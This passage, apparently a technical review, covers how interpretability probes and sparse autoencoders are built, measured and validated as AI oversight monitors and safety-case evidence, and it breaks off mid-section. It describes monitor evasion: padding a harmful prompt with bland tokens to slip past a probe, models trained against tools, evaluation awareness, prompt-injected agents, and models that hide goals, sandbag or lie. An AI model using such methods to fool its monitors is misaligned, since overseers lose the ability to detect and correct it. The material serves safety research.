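# Requirements for interpretability tools used in high-stakes AI oversight

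## What concept representations are and how they are used in oversight

Interpretability tools for AI oversight look for human concepts, such as deception or harmful intent, in the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. More familiar checks examine only what the model writes. Developers use interpretability tools mainly to raise alarms while a model is in service and to support a written argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. People block answers or release models based on the tools' readings, so it matters how often those readings are wrong and in which cases.

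### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, drawing on earlier tokens, and the model uses the result after the last layer to predict the next token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a 50-layer model yields 50,000 activations, and anyone building an interpretability tool has to choose which to use.

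Information about a concept may sit in only a few of those places. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested where LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, stores information about truth. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". The answer moved when they replaced activations over the city's name, over the end of the statement, or just before the answer. The end of the statement includes a full stop, which has no geographical meaning of its own, so an activation there that shifts the answer probably stores information about the statement as a whole. Marks and Tegmark took their later measurements of truth from that position, at layer 15.

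### Kinds of concept representation

A concept representation is a direction, feature, subspace or classifier in activation space that someone treats as standing for a human concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides the methods for finding these representations into two groups. Some researchers start with a concept and search the network for a part that matches it. Others break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does.

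A linear probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept chosen in advance. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. People label the training examples, say as deceptive or honest, and logistic regression, the usual training method, picks the weights that best separate the two groups. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can only find concepts that people have defined well enough to label. They also note that a probe that predicts the label correctly may rely on something that merely correlates with the concept, or on information that the model never uses.

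A difference-of-means direction needs the same labelled data but no training. It is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative examples, or $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. The result can differ from the direction that logistic regression finds. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, truth adds (1, 0) to it, and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature, such as formal tone, adds (1, 1) or (−1, −1). True statements then land at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves activations. Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away but separates all four points. The difference of means does not separate them, because it gives one true statement and one false one the same score of 0.

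Marks and Tegmark describe this effect and offer a correction for use when new data resemble the old. It uses the covariance of the data to tilt the difference of means in the same way. On their true/false datasets, both methods classified about equally well, but the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output. The choice between the methods therefore matters for a claim about how the model works, though it may hardly matter for an alarm.

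A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the network. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned features:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ gives the strength of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that the corresponding feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. Training requires many activations but no concept labels.

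Training an SAE doesn't reveal which feature, if any, represents deception, so labelled examples are needed afterwards to find it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, includes a test that compares each feature's average strength on positive and negative examples of a concept, keeps the few most relevant features and trains a probe on them. Another test checks for a fault called feature absorption. Because training penalises using many features, an SAE may learn "pig" and "mammal except pig" where a person would expect "pig" and "mammal", and a monitor that relied on the supposed mammal feature would then miss every pig.

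Some concepts need more than one dimension to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open-weight models, represent the days of the week in a circle. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might well be separable under that test, while the circle of weekdays is much less so. They found the circle without labels, by clustering SAE features that point in similar directions, and then showed by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with weekdays.

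Truth is a concept more closely related to oversight. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, and used this to explain why earlier probes failed on sentences containing "not". In a simplified version, the first coordinate is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second coordinate equals the first for affirmative statements and has the opposite sign for negated ones. True and false affirmative statements then sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe built only on affirmative statements points along (1, 1). It perfectly separates true affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", from false ones, but gives every negated statement a score of 0, whether true or false.

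Fitting such a subspace takes more labelling than fitting a single direction. The training procedure, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes step by step, needs one label for whether each statement is true and another for whether it is affirmative or negated. In *Truth is universal*, the method reached 95% accuracy on scenarios in which the model itself produced lies, against 79% for logistic regression. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that linear truth directions are reliable mainly when the model recalls a fact, and break down when judging a statement depends on computing and storing intermediate results.

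### From activations to an alarm

A representation becomes a monitor once somebody adds a rule for combining scores and a threshold. The simplest common version is the mean-pooled linear probe, given here in the notation of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose findings informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ at one chosen layer,

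$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(f + b), \qquad \text{alarm if score} > \tau$$

Here $w$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

In a small example, each token's activation is a pair of numbers, and the parameters are $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $\tau = 0.65$. Prompt A is a harmful request of three tokens with activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 0). Their dot products with $w$ are 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. Adding $b$ gives 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, which is above $\tau$, so the alarm sounds. Prompt B is harmless, with activations (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its dot products are −1, 1 and 0, which average 0, so the score is $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27, and the alarm does not sound.

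Adding nine bland tokens, each with a value of 0, to prompt A lowers the average from 3 to 0.75 and the score to 0.44, so the monitor lets the same harmful request through. The weights and the three harmful tokens are unchanged. The result differs only because of how the monitor combines the token values, so an assessor has to test the whole monitor and not just the direction inside it.

A monitor that checks answers as the model writes them cannot wait for the last token before averaging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on blocking harmful output, therefore uses probes that make a prediction at every token. This is practical because probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so they add little compute.

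### Counting the errors

Ten scored cases are enough to define the usual measures. Five are target cases, which the monitor should flag, and five are harmless. The ten cases include prompts A and B, and the threshold is still 0.65.

| Case | Kind | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | Target | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 (prompt A) | Target | 0.88 | Yes |
| 4 | Target | 0.80 | Yes |
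| 5 | Target | 0.70 | Yes |
| 6 (prompt A, padded) | Target | 0.44 | No |
| 7 | Harmless | 0.44 | No |
| 8 | Harmless | 0.35 | No |
| 9 (prompt B) | Harmless | 0.27 | No |
| 10 | Harmless | 0.10 | No |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of target cases that raise an alarm, here four of five, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here one of five, or 20%. Together, these two rates are the monitor's operating point, and moving the threshold changes it.

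The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Five target and five harmless cases make 25 pairs. Target cases 2 to 5 each outscore four harmless cases, which gives 16 wins. Target case 6 outscores three and ties with one, adding 3.5. The AUROC is therefore 19.5/25, or 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the average for random scores.

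A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose the operator can tolerate no false alarms on these cases. The threshold must then rise to 0.95 to avoid flagging the harmless case with that score, and the monitor catches nothing, even though its AUROC is still 0.78. Researchers often report AUROC because it lets them compare monitors without agreeing on a threshold, but an operator has to choose a threshold to run the monitor.

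The FPR also depends on which harmless cases it is measured on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Their FPR would presumably have been far lower on ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes or holiday plans.

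### Live monitoring and safety cases

Anthropic uses a probe to monitor live traffic to its Claude models for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two stages together refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The first-stage probe can have a much higher false positive rate, because a false alarm there only sends the exchange to the second stage, and the user never notices.

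A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports take roughly this form, and interpretability supplies a small part of the evidence. The April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview addresses the possibility that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Researchers inhibited internal vectors related to awareness of being evaluated, then repeated a range of behavioural tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

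Anthropic counted this as some evidence against misbehaviour that appears only when a situation seems real. But it acknowledged having no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose such misbehaviour, and it relied more on records of real use inside the company. If those vectors don't represent the model's awareness of being tested, the fact that little changed doesn't show that little is hidden. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as numbered claims and still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

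An assessor needs to test five properties before relying on a tool in either role. Concept validity means that the representation tracks the intended concept rather than something that often occurs with it, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. Calibration, for an alarm, means that the threshold keeps the false-positive rate in use within the false-alarm budget, the highest rate the operator can tolerate. Coverage is the share of target cases that the tool detects, reported separately for each kind of case because a good average can hide a kind that the tool never catches. Behaviour under shift is how the error rates change when the data in use differ from the data used to develop the tool, for instance because conversations grow longer. Adversarial robustness is how well the tool still detects its targets when an adversary changes behaviour in response to it.

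## Stating what the tool must do before testing it

An assessor cannot test these properties without knowing what the tool is for, because the same performance can be good enough for one job and too weak for another. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to pick out conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Their best probe caught 43% of these conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. They judged that too weak for a monitor that works alone and whose false alarms affect users, but thought probes could still work as a first filter, where a false alarm only prompts a closer look.

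In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly proposed judging the credibility of an AI model only for a stated "context of use", meaning how the model is used to answer a particular question. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators establish, before building an AI evaluation, which decisions depend on it and whether the result decides the matter alone or goes to experts. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no accuracy figure is high enough for every use, because the evidence needed depends partly on how severe the errors are and whether anyone can reverse them. For example, a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas an operator can still release an answer that was wrongly blocked.

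### Eight things to fix in advance

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) lists eight things that an assessor of an activation monitor should specify before testing, and calls the list an Operational Validity Contract. A test result holds only under the contract's terms, and anyone who changes a term has to show that the result still holds.

One of Gao's own monitors, for example, watches an agent (a language model that uses tools such as email) as it works through tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Some tool results contain an instruction planted by an attacker (a prompt injection). The monitor reads one activation just after the agent receives the planted instruction and predicts whether the agent will carry it out.

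| Field | What the assessor states | The AgentDojo monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or event to detect | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a rival without access to activations could read at that moment | The whole visible history, up to and including the planted instruction |
| Identity | What counts as the same case, so that it cannot appear in both training and test data | The user's task, with the model and its settings held fixed |
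| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | At the agent's next step, before it acts |
| Unit | What one alarm is charged to | One security case, which the agent attempts ten times |
| Comparator | The rival that the monitor has to beat | A classifier using word patterns, tool information and forecasts from a larger language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Harmless attempts from separate cases, with budgets of 5% and 10% |
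| Cost | The price of false alarms, misses and running the monitor | False alarms weighed against catches; review time and blocked work left unmeasured |

If a tool's target is stated loosely, the tool can score well on a test without doing what its operator needs. McKenzie and colleagues' probe is meant to detect high-stakes conversations, so it should flag a worried parent's question about a child's fever. An operator looking for misuse would count that flag as a false alarm.

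The identity field guards against a monitor that scores well only by recognising cases it has already seen. Ten attempts at one task share most of their text, so a probe trained on five of them has an unfair advantage when tested on the other five. In a published dataset on refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the training set.

Observability and the comparator should be stated together. A model computes its activations from the text by fixed rules, so anyone with the text and the weights could recompute them. Gao writes this as $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$, meaning that once the observable text $O$ is known, the activation $A$ carries no further information about the target $Y$. A text classifier with unlimited data and computing power could therefore match any probe. Real classifiers have limits, and a probe may beat them because the model has already done most of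 the computation. That is a good reason to use a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe has found an intention that the text could never reveal. If the comparator is given less text than the model was, for instance because it lacks the system prompt, the claim must include that difference.

Timing matters most for agents, because an alarm can be correct and still useless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe an agent that commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and at message 68 mails the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and one at message 71 would come too late. They therefore credit a monitor only if its first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. Their monitors read text, but monitors that read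 activations face the same problem. When a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, all their monitors did poorly by this measure, even though those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95.

### Three levels of claim

Gao sorts claims about a monitor into three levels, each of which requires everything below it.

The weakest claim is that the model has an accessible representation of the target, meaning that its activations contain information about the target in a form a probe can use. A probe supports this claim if it is fixed during development and then ranks target cases above harmless ones on new data. Ranking alone cannot support a stronger claim, however high the probe's AUROC.

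Restricted predictive value means that the probe also outperforms a strong baseline given the same text at the same moment. The gain must be larger than chance would explain, with related cases grouped so that ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent results. The value is "restricted" because the claim covers only that baseline, and a better text classifier might match the probe.

A claim that an alarm policy is valid covers the whole monitor. The developer must have set the alarm threshold on data separate from the test data and stated how much weight it gives to false alarms and missed targets. On the test data, the monitor must stay within its false-alarm limit and catch the required share of targets. The test must include enough targets to measure that share reliably.

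Gao checks these requirements in order and counts missing evidence as a failure, so nobody can excuse an alarm's poor results by redefining its target after the test. None of the four monitors in the paper reached the top level. This shows that the scheme can reject weak claims, but nobody yet knows how well a monitor that passed would work in deployment.

The benefit of acting on an alarm needs a separate test, because even a valid alarm policy might not improve outcomes. Gao cites research in which interventions triggered by a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful.

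### What counts as one alarm

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to book a trip, and a monitor checks each step. The user doesn't care which step set off a false alarm, only that the booking stopped. If each check has an FPR of 5% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless booking is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A developer could truthfully report a false positive rate of 5% per check for a monitor that interrupts 40% of harmless tasks, if each task involves ten independent checks. With five checks per task, the monitor would interrupt 23% of harmless tasks, and with twenty it would interrupt 64%. To interrupt only 5% of harmless tasks with ten checks each, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% per check.

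A monitor's errors on the steps of a task are rarely independent, because the steps share much of their text. Gao shows that, without any assumption about dependence, ten checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each can interrupt anywhere from 5% to 50% of harmless tasks. The rate is 5% if all ten checks raise false alarms on the same tasks, and 50% if no two ever do. The only way to find a monitor's actual rate is to run it on whole harmless tasks and count how many it interrupts.

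The same problem arises within a single answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that at least one step in a safe sequence raises an alarm. A probe that makes a prediction at every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in one long answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reduces this risk by averaging the probe's output over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token is less likely to block an answer.

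The unit also has to match how the agent will work once deployed. Gao counted ten attempts at a task as one unit to test systems that may retry. If an agent tries only once, the monitor has fewer chances to raise a false alarm or catch an attack, so the operator would need a new threshold and a new test.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 40%, close to what McKenzie and colleagues measured. The monitor catches four harmful requests and misses six. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,990 harmless requests. If a person takes five minutes to check each alarm, the service needs about 100 full-time reviewers to find four harmful requests a day.

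The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict bad behaviour, calculates it for a stated base rate $\pi$, the share of all cases that are targets:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

With $\pi$ at 10 in a million, precision is 0.04%, or one correct alarm in 2,500. On a test set in which half the cases are targets, the same monitor's precision is 98%. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their evaluation data this way, which is reasonable for comparing probes but gives little indication of an operator's workload. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary that combines precision and TPR, because it changes with the share of harmful cases. They instead report the TPR at a fixed FPR, which the operator can set according to how many false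 alarms people have time to review.

A second check that takes little compute can make 10,000 false alarms a day acceptable. Suppose it passes on 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. That leaves about 100 false alarms and three or four harmful requests, which one reviewer can get through in a day. The second check has to run on only 1% of traffic. Anthropic's two-stage system works this way, with a looser first stage. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared about 99% of that. Kramár and colleagues similarly used a language model only on inputs where the probe was unsure, which were under 10% of the total.

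This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, warns that two stages built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. In the worst case, the second check would confirm all 10,000 false alarms. It may be better to pair a text classifier with a probe than with another text classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers.

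A second check also cannot catch the six harmful requests the monitor missed. The operator can catch more of them by lowering the first threshold. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes caught substantially more at an FPR of 20% to 40%, which at a million requests a day means 200,000 to 400,000 second checks. A high first-stage FPR is therefore acceptable when escalation does not burden the user and the second check uses little enough compute to run at that volume, makes different mistakes from the first, and finishes before the harm is done.

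An operator still has to decide how many false alarms one catch is worth. Kramár and colleagues state the weights they used to choose a threshold: 50 for the FPR on ordinary requests, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. In the example service, this makes 10,000 false alarms as bad as one missed harmful request, which may or may not be what an operator intends. The same weights would imply a different ratio at another base rate, so the cost field should also include the expected number of harmful requests.

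### How the requirements differ between uses

Monitoring is only one use of interpretability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, compares several uses by how much confidence they require in a technique's conclusions and how widely those conclusions have to apply.

Debugging and red teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail) require the least from an interpretability tool. The tool only has to suggest where to look, since people will check each suggestion by other means. It can also be specific to the failure or domain under study.

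A monitor that uses little compute can also rely on a low-confidence technique, because its developers can measure its errors directly without knowing exactly what the probe responds to. But that measurement covers only the kinds of input in the test, and Shah and colleagues say a monitor also has to recognise attacks that first appear after deployment. A very reliable monitor would need a high-confidence technique.

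The demands are greatest when a developer wants to use a model's internals to argue that the model is safe to deploy. Shah and colleagues think that even a weak technique adds something to an evaluation, but that a technique must provide high confidence to carry much weight in a safety case. In 2025, they judged interpretability "very far" from that level. None of the seven families of technique they rated scored above medium. Probing and dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs, both scored low. A standard probe shows only a correlation, while SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still finds it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for crucial failures that other methods handle poorly.

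A developer whose safety case relies on a tool finding nothing has to show that the tool has few false negatives, so that it would have found a problem if there were one. An alarm system, by contrast, has to limit false positives because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a tool with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1% raises no alarm. The chance of deception falls only to about 6%, whereas with a TPR of 99% it would fall to about 0.1%.

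Robustness matters most when a model could learn to defeat the tool. Shah and colleagues discuss this risk in the context of amplified oversight, in which people use AI to help them judge another AI's work. For example, an interpretability tool might highlight the claims a model is least sure of. If training rewards the model based on the tool's readings, the model may learn to produce good readings without behaving better. Shah and colleagues warn that training against interpretability tools makes the tools untrustworthy for assurance. A developer who plans to cite a tool in a safety case therefore has to keep it out of training or hold back a separate tool.

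The requirements for three common uses follow from these differences. Here, "auditing aid" means a tool that helps investigators search a model for problems.

| | Misuse monitor | Auditing aid | Safety-case claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allow, escalate or block a request | Where investigators look next | Whether to deploy a model |
| Unit | A request, or a whole agent task | A lead to follow up | A model version in a stated deployment |
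| Main error to limit | False alarms, at a TPR worth having | Missed leads; false ones cost investigators time | Misses, since silence counts as evidence of safety |
| Figures to demand | FPR per unit after all stages, TPR at the same threshold, and expected base rate | Share of top-ranked leads that prove real | TPR for each kind of misbehaviour that the claim rules out |
| Confidence in what the tool reads | Low for a first filter, high for a very reliable monitor | Low, if investigators confirm each lead | High, with causal tests |
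| Generality | Ordinary traffic and new kinds of attack | The case under investigation | Every situation that the claim covers |
| Robustness | Against users who reword requests to avoid detection | Little, unless the model has trained against the tool | Against a model that may behave differently in tests |
| Gao's claim level | Valid alarm policy | Accessible representation | Beyond all three, which concern only prediction and alarms |

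## Checking that the representation tracks the intended concept

A probe can do well on a test set while detecting something other than the concept its developers intended. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to predict whether a problem called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. The 750 problems came from three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning. At layer 32 the probe was 100% accurate. But the benchmarks also differed in layout and vocabulary, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would have been equally accurate.

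The researchers then removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three classes. But in these data the benchmark and the label always coincide, so removing one removes the other, and accuracy would have fallen this far even if the probe had been tracking reasoning. Determining what the probe tracks would require data in which the benchmark and the label do not always coincide.

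Probes for deception have a similar weakness. Earlier probes separated deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, but according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they partly fire on scenarios that are merely about deception. For example, people discussing a fraud investigation may talk a lot about lying even though none of them lies.

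### Why deception is hard to label

People can usually tell whether a text is about chemistry by reading it. To label a text as deceptive, they also need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

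Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it misleads Alice but probably isn't trying to make her believe anything in particular. A harder case is a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, under rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which might be a plan to conceal information or just a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

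A model that says something false may be playing a role, as an actor does, without trying to deceive the user. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who is covering up an incident when the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction.

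The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to stop Gemini from claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Labelling the claim a lie assumes that Gemini still believes it is Gemini, but its behaviour suggests otherwise. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour, so the evidence has to come from several related situations rather than one transcript.

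They also consider five ways around these problems. They find all of them useful and none sufficient.

| Workaround | What it offers | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent | Falsehoods are easier to elicit | The label still depends on beliefs, so reflexes, fiction and changed beliefs raise the same doubts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A model that writes down a plan to deceive is a clear case | Unwritten deception counts as honest, so the test may reward a detector of talk about deception |
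| Fine-tune a known belief into a model | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | Training may change only what the model says, and a model that hides the belief makes this harder to check |
| Study deception in realistic use | An agent's actions are evidence of its beliefs | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | It might work | Nobody can show that it works without confirmed examples of strategic deception |

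### Detecting knowing falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect known falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly supports it, the model expresses it once they remove some pressure to say otherwise, or the model's training required it. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text shows whether the model's statement is false, then tested them on lies that cannot be identified from the text.

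In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which the wording can't explain. Fine-tuning could have made the two models' activations differ for other reasons. The researchers also questioned each of eight models about goals it had and goals it didn't, which helps address this concern. The AUROC was above 0.9 for five of them, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

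However, a much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues again questioned the labels when the probe failed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on the model meant to underperform at mathematics. They argue that this model may not have believed it had that goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Another model promoted a cloud provider to enterprise customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to them but only 2% of the same denials to free users, perhaps because the model "believes" it has no such goal when talking to free users. These explanations may well be right, but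 an assessor who accepts them needs evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. Otherwise, every miss can be attributed to a labelling error.

### Different kinds of lie

A probe may also detect one kind of lie and fail on another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes mostly on simple lies and tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models for different reasons. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic regression probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The last column is for a probe that was trained and tested within the same set and reads a follow-up question at the greater depth.

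| What the model lies about | 20% of the way through the layers | 66% of the way | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

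An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since it means that a random honest answer got a higher deception score than a random lie 87% of the time. Reversing the probe's sign would correct this on the current set but make the probe perform badly on the first. All six types of probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained on other data scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this set at the greater depth. The researchers infer that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways, though they think the gap between their synthetic training data and the test prompts also contributed. The probes may also partly track something like caution, which could go with honesty in the training data and with lying in this set.

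The researchers also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best type of lie to train on depended on the test set and the layer, and mixing all three never gave the best result. They tested only two layers and did no significance tests, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.84 and 0.13 is hard to dismiss. The high scores in the last column show that the activations separate lies from honest answers within each set, although a probe trained that way can also use any other difference between the two groups.

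Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with far more varied training data, so that variety may be part of the remedy. But they used different models and tests, so the results are only roughly comparable. Until a tool has passed tests on several kinds of lie, its specification should list the kinds it has been shown to detect instead of "deception" in general.

### Harmful models that are not lying

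Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that does harm without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two modified versions of Mistral 7B that responded with hostility to at least 95% of questions about weight. The "Liar" gave no reason, while the "Fanatic" wrote reasoning that presented the hostility as protecting the user. At layers 16 to 21, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time but the Fanatic only 21% of the time, less often than the unmodified model (33%). Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect internal conflict, not whether a model's values are good.

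The evidence that the Fanatic believed its reasoning is weaker. A second probe, applied just before the answer, never flagged the Fanatic after reasoning the model had written itself, but always flagged it after reasoning with the same meaning from another source. A settled belief shouldn't depend on wording. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict harmful behaviour whose trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, which no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. The theorem doesn't explain the experiment, because a question about weight is an easy trigger to recognise. The experiment also covered only small models, of 4 to 7 billion parameters.

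However one interprets the experiment, a model can be misaligned without lying, because a model that openly pursues a bad goal has nothing to lie about. When a valid deception probe detects no deception, this shows at most that the model wasn't knowingly saying false things in the cases tested. A developer needs a further argument to conclude that the model's goals are acceptable.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

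A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model uses the concept if changing that part of the activations changes what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling it to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used the truth direction from *Truth is universal*, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

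They split the activations at layer 20 into SAE features and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would move the model's preference between "True" and "False". The rankings had little in common, with only 22 features in the top 200 of both. The researchers then removed a set $S$ of features from each activation $h$,

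$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, and counted how many answers flipped.

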